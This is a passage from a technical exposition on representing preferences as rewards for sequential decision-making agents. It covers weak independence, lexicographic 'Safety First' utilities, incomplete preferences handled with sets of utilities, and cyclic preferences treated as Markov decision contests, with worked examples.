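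An agent with limited memory must treat some histories alike. It can still follow an optimal policy if each group of same-length histories it can't tell apart has an action that is best after all of them. Colaço Carr and colleagues claim that this condition is also necessary, but it isn't always. Suppose someone considers any chance of success as good as certain success, which is a weakly independent preference. The agent must press the left button after one history and the right button after another, but it can't tell the two histories apart. Neither button is best after both, but choosing by coin toss is optimal because it gives some chance of success after each. This can't happen under full independence, because mixing a worse action with the best one always makes the result worse.

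Weak independence matters in the proof only because it lets us improve a plan by improving its continuations. Haskell assumes this property directly and calls it dynamic consistency. He shows that, under some further conditions on continuity and the available choices, a step-by-step search finds an optimal policy for problems of fixed length, even if the preference violates independence.

### A complete ranking with no optimal policy

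Completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that a reward function can express a preference, as another example adapted from Colaço Carr and colleagues shows. An agent twice chooses to work (W) or pause (P) while watching a light that starts green and is equally likely to be green or red after each action. If a run is certain to begin with a green light, a pause and another green light, the person wants as much work as possible. Otherwise, they want as little as possible. These preferences are complete and transitive because they rank lotteries by a score, which is the expected number of W steps in the first case and minus that number in the second.

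At the start, no policy can guarantee a second green light, so the best plan is never to work, which scores 0. Planning to work if the light is green again after a pause scores −1/2. But once the agent has paused and the light is green again, the run is certain to have the required beginning. Working then scores 1, and pausing scores 0. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best one step later, so no policy is optimal after every history.

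Few people would have this preference, but the constrained goals in the earlier sections cause the same problem. The agent that faced a coin toss planned to choose $b$ if the coin landed heads, then preferred $a$ when it did. However, the theorem requires weak independence only for attainable trajectories. If every possible run meets the safety requirement, a constrained goal ranks lotteries only by their expected base score, and an optimal policy exists.

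### Rewards in order of priority

If only continuity fails, each outcome still has a utility, but that utility is a list of numbers. To compare two lotteries, we take the expected value of each entry and prefer the lottery whose first expected value is higher. If the first values are equal, we compare the second, and so on. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way a dictionary orders words. Hausner proved that a preference over lotteries on finitely many outcomes can be represented this way exactly when it satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence.

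For the robot whose owner ranks delivery above quietness, the list is (delivery, quietness). We can multiply either score by a positive number, add constants, or add any multiple of the delivery score to the quietness score without changing how the list ranks lotteries. The last change preserves the ranking because quietness matters only when two lotteries have equal delivery scores, and then both quietness scores change by the same amount. But we can't add quietness to delivery, because quietness could then outweigh a small difference in the chance of delivery.

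*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the levels of priority by sorting differences in preference into classes. Roughly, two differences are in the same class if a large enough multiple of the smaller one outweighs the larger. No multiple of a difference in quietness outweighs a difference in delivery, so quietness and delivery need separate entries.

As mentioned earlier, Shakerinava and colleagues use lists as rewards and matrices as multipliers. They extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of steps by adding their repaired version of memorylessness to its three conditions. With two entries, the rule for a step that doesn't end the run is

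$$u_1(t\cdot h)=r_1+g_{11}\,u_1(h),\qquad u_2(t\cdot h)=r_2+g_{21}\,u_1(h)+g_{22}\,u_2(h),$$

where $g_{11}$ and $g_{22}$ are positive. As before, the higher-priority entry may affect the lower one, but not the reverse. If the preference also satisfies temporal gamma-indifference with the same multiplier for every step, the matrix reduces to that one number.

The printed theorem guarantees a finite list, which is too strong when histories can have any length. Suppose someone prefers work to a pause at every step, and gives each step absolute priority over all later ones. This preference satisfies all the conditions, including memorylessness, but it needs a separate entry for every step. If a single lottery can also have infinitely many outcomes, even an ordinary infinite list may be too short. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) represents such preferences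 with transfinite sequences, which can continue after infinitely many entries.

### Putting safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough for a goal if continuity fails only because of one outcome that is "infinitely bad". Under their Safety First condition, any chance of this outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery that avoids it. Continuity must still hold among the safe lotteries.

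A safe outcome then has utility $(0,u')$, where $u'$ is its ordinary utility, and the infinitely bad outcome has utility $(-1,0)$. For a lottery, the first entry is minus the probability of the infinitely bad outcome, and the second is the expected utility from the safe outcomes. The table compares this preference with the earlier one for the truck.

| Plan | Chance of a crash | Earlier score | Utility under Safety First |
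|---|---|---|---|
| Road, drive slowly | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Road, drive fast | 0.1 | −1.11 | (−0.1, 0.9) |
| Pass, then arrive late | 0.5 | −1.65 | (−0.5, 0) |
| Pass, then arrive on time | 0.5 | −1.65 | (−0.5, 0.5) |

Both preferences rank every safe plan above every risky one, and both favor driving slowly on the road. But under Safety First, the two plans for the pass no longer tie, because equally risky plans can differ in their second entry. The designer can therefore give safety absolute priority without violating independence. This seems the better way to state the goal, since it still gives a reason to plan for on-time arrival when the truck is on the pass.

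In a longer run, the utility of a step $t$ followed by a lottery $A$ is

$$u(t\cdot A)=\bigl(u_1(A),\;(1+u_1(A))\,r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u_2(A)\bigr),$$

provided that $t$ doesn't end the run. Since $1+u_1(A)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, the reward for $t$ counts only in runs that avoid disaster. If a step earns 10, and a 10% chance of disaster follows with no further reward, the utility is (−0.1, 9).

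Shakerinava and colleagues compare this approach with penalties and constraints, using an agent that can reach a target faster by crossing a dangerous area. With a penalty, or with a constraint that permits some risk, the agent may still take the shortcut. It goes around if it puts safety first or if its constraint permits no risk. If every route is dangerous, no route satisfies the no-risk constraint, but an agent that puts safety first still takes the least dangerous one.

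As with the parcel robot, a single reward with a large penalty can often produce the same behaviour in a known environment. With a reward of 1 for arriving on time and −10 for a crash, the truck drives slowly when driving fast carries a 10% risk of a crash, but it would drive fast if the risk were 1%.

### How priorities affect the search for a policy

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that an environment with lexicographic rewards, like an ordinary MDP, has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Their proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every diagonal entry of each matrix is below 1.

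Their proof also gives a method, which first solves the problem for the first entry alone and, in each state, keeps only the actions that are optimal for it. All policies that use only these actions do equally well on the first entry. The method then solves the smaller problem for the second entry and continues down the list.

Constrained problems lack this property. In Szepesvári's example, the best permitted policy depends on where the agent is likely to start. When the agent starts on the left with probability 2/3, that policy randomises, moving right half of the time. If the agent always starts on the left, it must never move, because moving would break the safety requirement.

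The theorem as stated doesn't cover the Safety First rule, because the rule's first entry has a multiplier of 1. The conclusion still holds if the multipliers for the second entry are below 1. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest possible chance of ever reaching disaster from state $s$, with $V=1$ after a disaster. If an agent takes only the safest actions, the expected value of $V$ stays the same at every step. The chance that disaster has already happened is at most this expected value, so it never exceeds the $V$ of the starting state. Any policy that uses only these actions is therefore as safe as possible, and the rest of the proof works as before.

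A multiplier of 1 causes trouble when the first priority is to achieve something. Suppose the robot's first priority is to deliver the parcel eventually, and its second is to avoid noise, with later noise counting less. Only moving makes noise. Waiting one more step never reduces the chance of an eventual delivery, so the method keeps both actions. It then chooses the quieter one in every state, and the robot waits forever. No optimal policy exists, because delivering one step later is always slightly better. A multiplier below 1 for the first entry solves this, but it also gives an earlier delivery priority over avoiding any amount of noise.

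The method is also sensitive to small errors, since two estimated values are almost never exactly equal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) therefore keeps every action whose cost is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. The losses can add up. If $\varepsilon$ allows an extra risk of 0.001 at each step, a run of 100 steps may carry an extra risk of 0.1, so a designer who wants strict priority has to choose $\varepsilon$ based on the whole run.

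### Several utilities for one preference

The search for an optimal policy chose the best action after each history, which requires completeness. According to McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness is an appropriate idealisation. Unlike Aumann's single utility, a set $\mathcal U$ of utilities can represent an incomplete preference exactly. It does so if

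$$A\preceq B\iff \mathbb E_A[u]\le\mathbb E_B[u]\quad\text{for every }u\in\mathcal U.$$

Two lotteries are then incomparable exactly when the first has higher expected utility than the second under some functions in the set and lower under others. For the person who valued happiness and justice but had no fixed rate for trading one against the other, the set needs only two functions, the happiness score and the justice score.

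*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves that such a set exists for any preference that satisfies the other standard conditions, if the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite set does. The set is unique except for changes that don't affect the comparisons. For instance, we could add the average of happiness and justice, because any lottery that is at least as good on both scores is also at least as good on their average.

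The usual continuity condition needs a different form here because, if $B$ is incomparable with both $A$ and $C$, there may be no mixture of $A$ and $C$ that ties with it. McCarthy and colleagues instead require that if $B$ becomes strictly better than $C$ whenever we mix in any amount of $A$, then $B$ itself is at least as good as $C$. Together with transitivity and independence, this condition guarantees a set of utilities for lotteries over finite histories, provided that there are countably many histories and each lottery has finitely many outcomes. For uncountable sets of outcomes, such as all endless trajectories, they prove that the condition is not enough.

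When a preference is incomplete, there may be no policy at least as good as all the others. The natural replacement is an undominated policy, one that no other policy strictly beats. In the earlier example, the option with happiness and justice scores of (1.5, 1.5) was undominated, although no weighting made it the best. But if the agent can toss a coin between the other two options, (3, 1) and (1, 3), it gets expected scores of (2, 2), which are better than (1.5, 1.5) on both happiness and justice.

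Allowing random choices makes it easier to find undominated policies with ordinary rewards. Suppose the preference has finitely many utilities, the environment is known and finite, and all runs have the same length. Then a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the utilities in which every weight is positive. Zero weights aren't safe because if justice has no weight, for example, (3, 0) ties with (3, 1), and the agent may choose the worse one.

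The connection is weaker for larger sets of lotteries and utilities. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that maximising one function from the set that Dubra and colleagues describe can give a dominated lottery, and some undominated lotteries may maximise none of them. He identifies the preferences that have a compact set of utilities, each of which respects every strict preference and every tie. For these preferences, maximising each utility in turn finds exactly the undominated lotteries, as long as the agent can also choose any mixture of its options.

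### Settling incomparable choices one at a time

An agent that picks an undominated option at every step can still end up with a dominated plan. Suppose a fair coin decides which choice the agent faces. On heads, it can get scores of (3, 0) or (0, 1) for happiness and justice, and on tails, it can get (1, 0) or (0, 3). Neither option dominates the other in either case. But if the agent takes (0, 1) on heads and (1, 0) on tails, its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5). The opposite choices would give (1.5, 1.5).

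The agent gave up three units of happiness for one of justice on heads, and three units of justice for one of happiness on tails. Each trade was permissible on its own, but no single exchange rate justifies both. So the backward search fails without completeness, because it would find two acceptable actions after each result of the toss and could combine the wrong ones.

The same problem can occur over time. An agent that holds (3.1, 1) might swap it for (1, 3), which is incomparable, and later swap (1, 3) for (3, 1), which is also incomparable. It ends up with less happiness than it started with and no more justice.

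The designer can prevent this by having the agent commit to an undominated plan at the start, or by fixing positive weights for the whole run. Fixing the weights amounts to choosing a reward, so standard learning methods apply. The designer can still use different weights in the next run, or show the person several undominated policies and let them choose.

### Cyclic preferences

Cycles are a different problem, because every option in a cycle is strictly worse than another. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) shows that preferences satisfying independence can have a representation even if they are neither transitive nor continuous. But representing a cycle doesn't determine which option an agent should take.

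One possibility is to judge policies by how they perform against each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the reward in an MDP with a preference margin, a number that measures how strongly one state-action pair is preferred to another. It calls the result a Markov decision contest. A policy solves the contest if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero.

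In the earlier example with three responses to a prompt, each response beat one of the others in 2/3 of the judgments and lost to the other in 2/3, so its margins are 1/3 and −1/3. A policy that always gives the same response loses to one that always gives the response that beats it. A policy that picks each response with probability 1/3 has an average margin of (0 + 1/3 − 1/3)/3 = 0 against any single response, and therefore against any random choice among them. It is the only solution, because a policy with any other probabilities would lose to some other policy, as in rock, paper, scissors. With an ordinary average reward, some deterministic policy would have been optimal, under the standard assumption that every policy has a single long-run pattern of visits.
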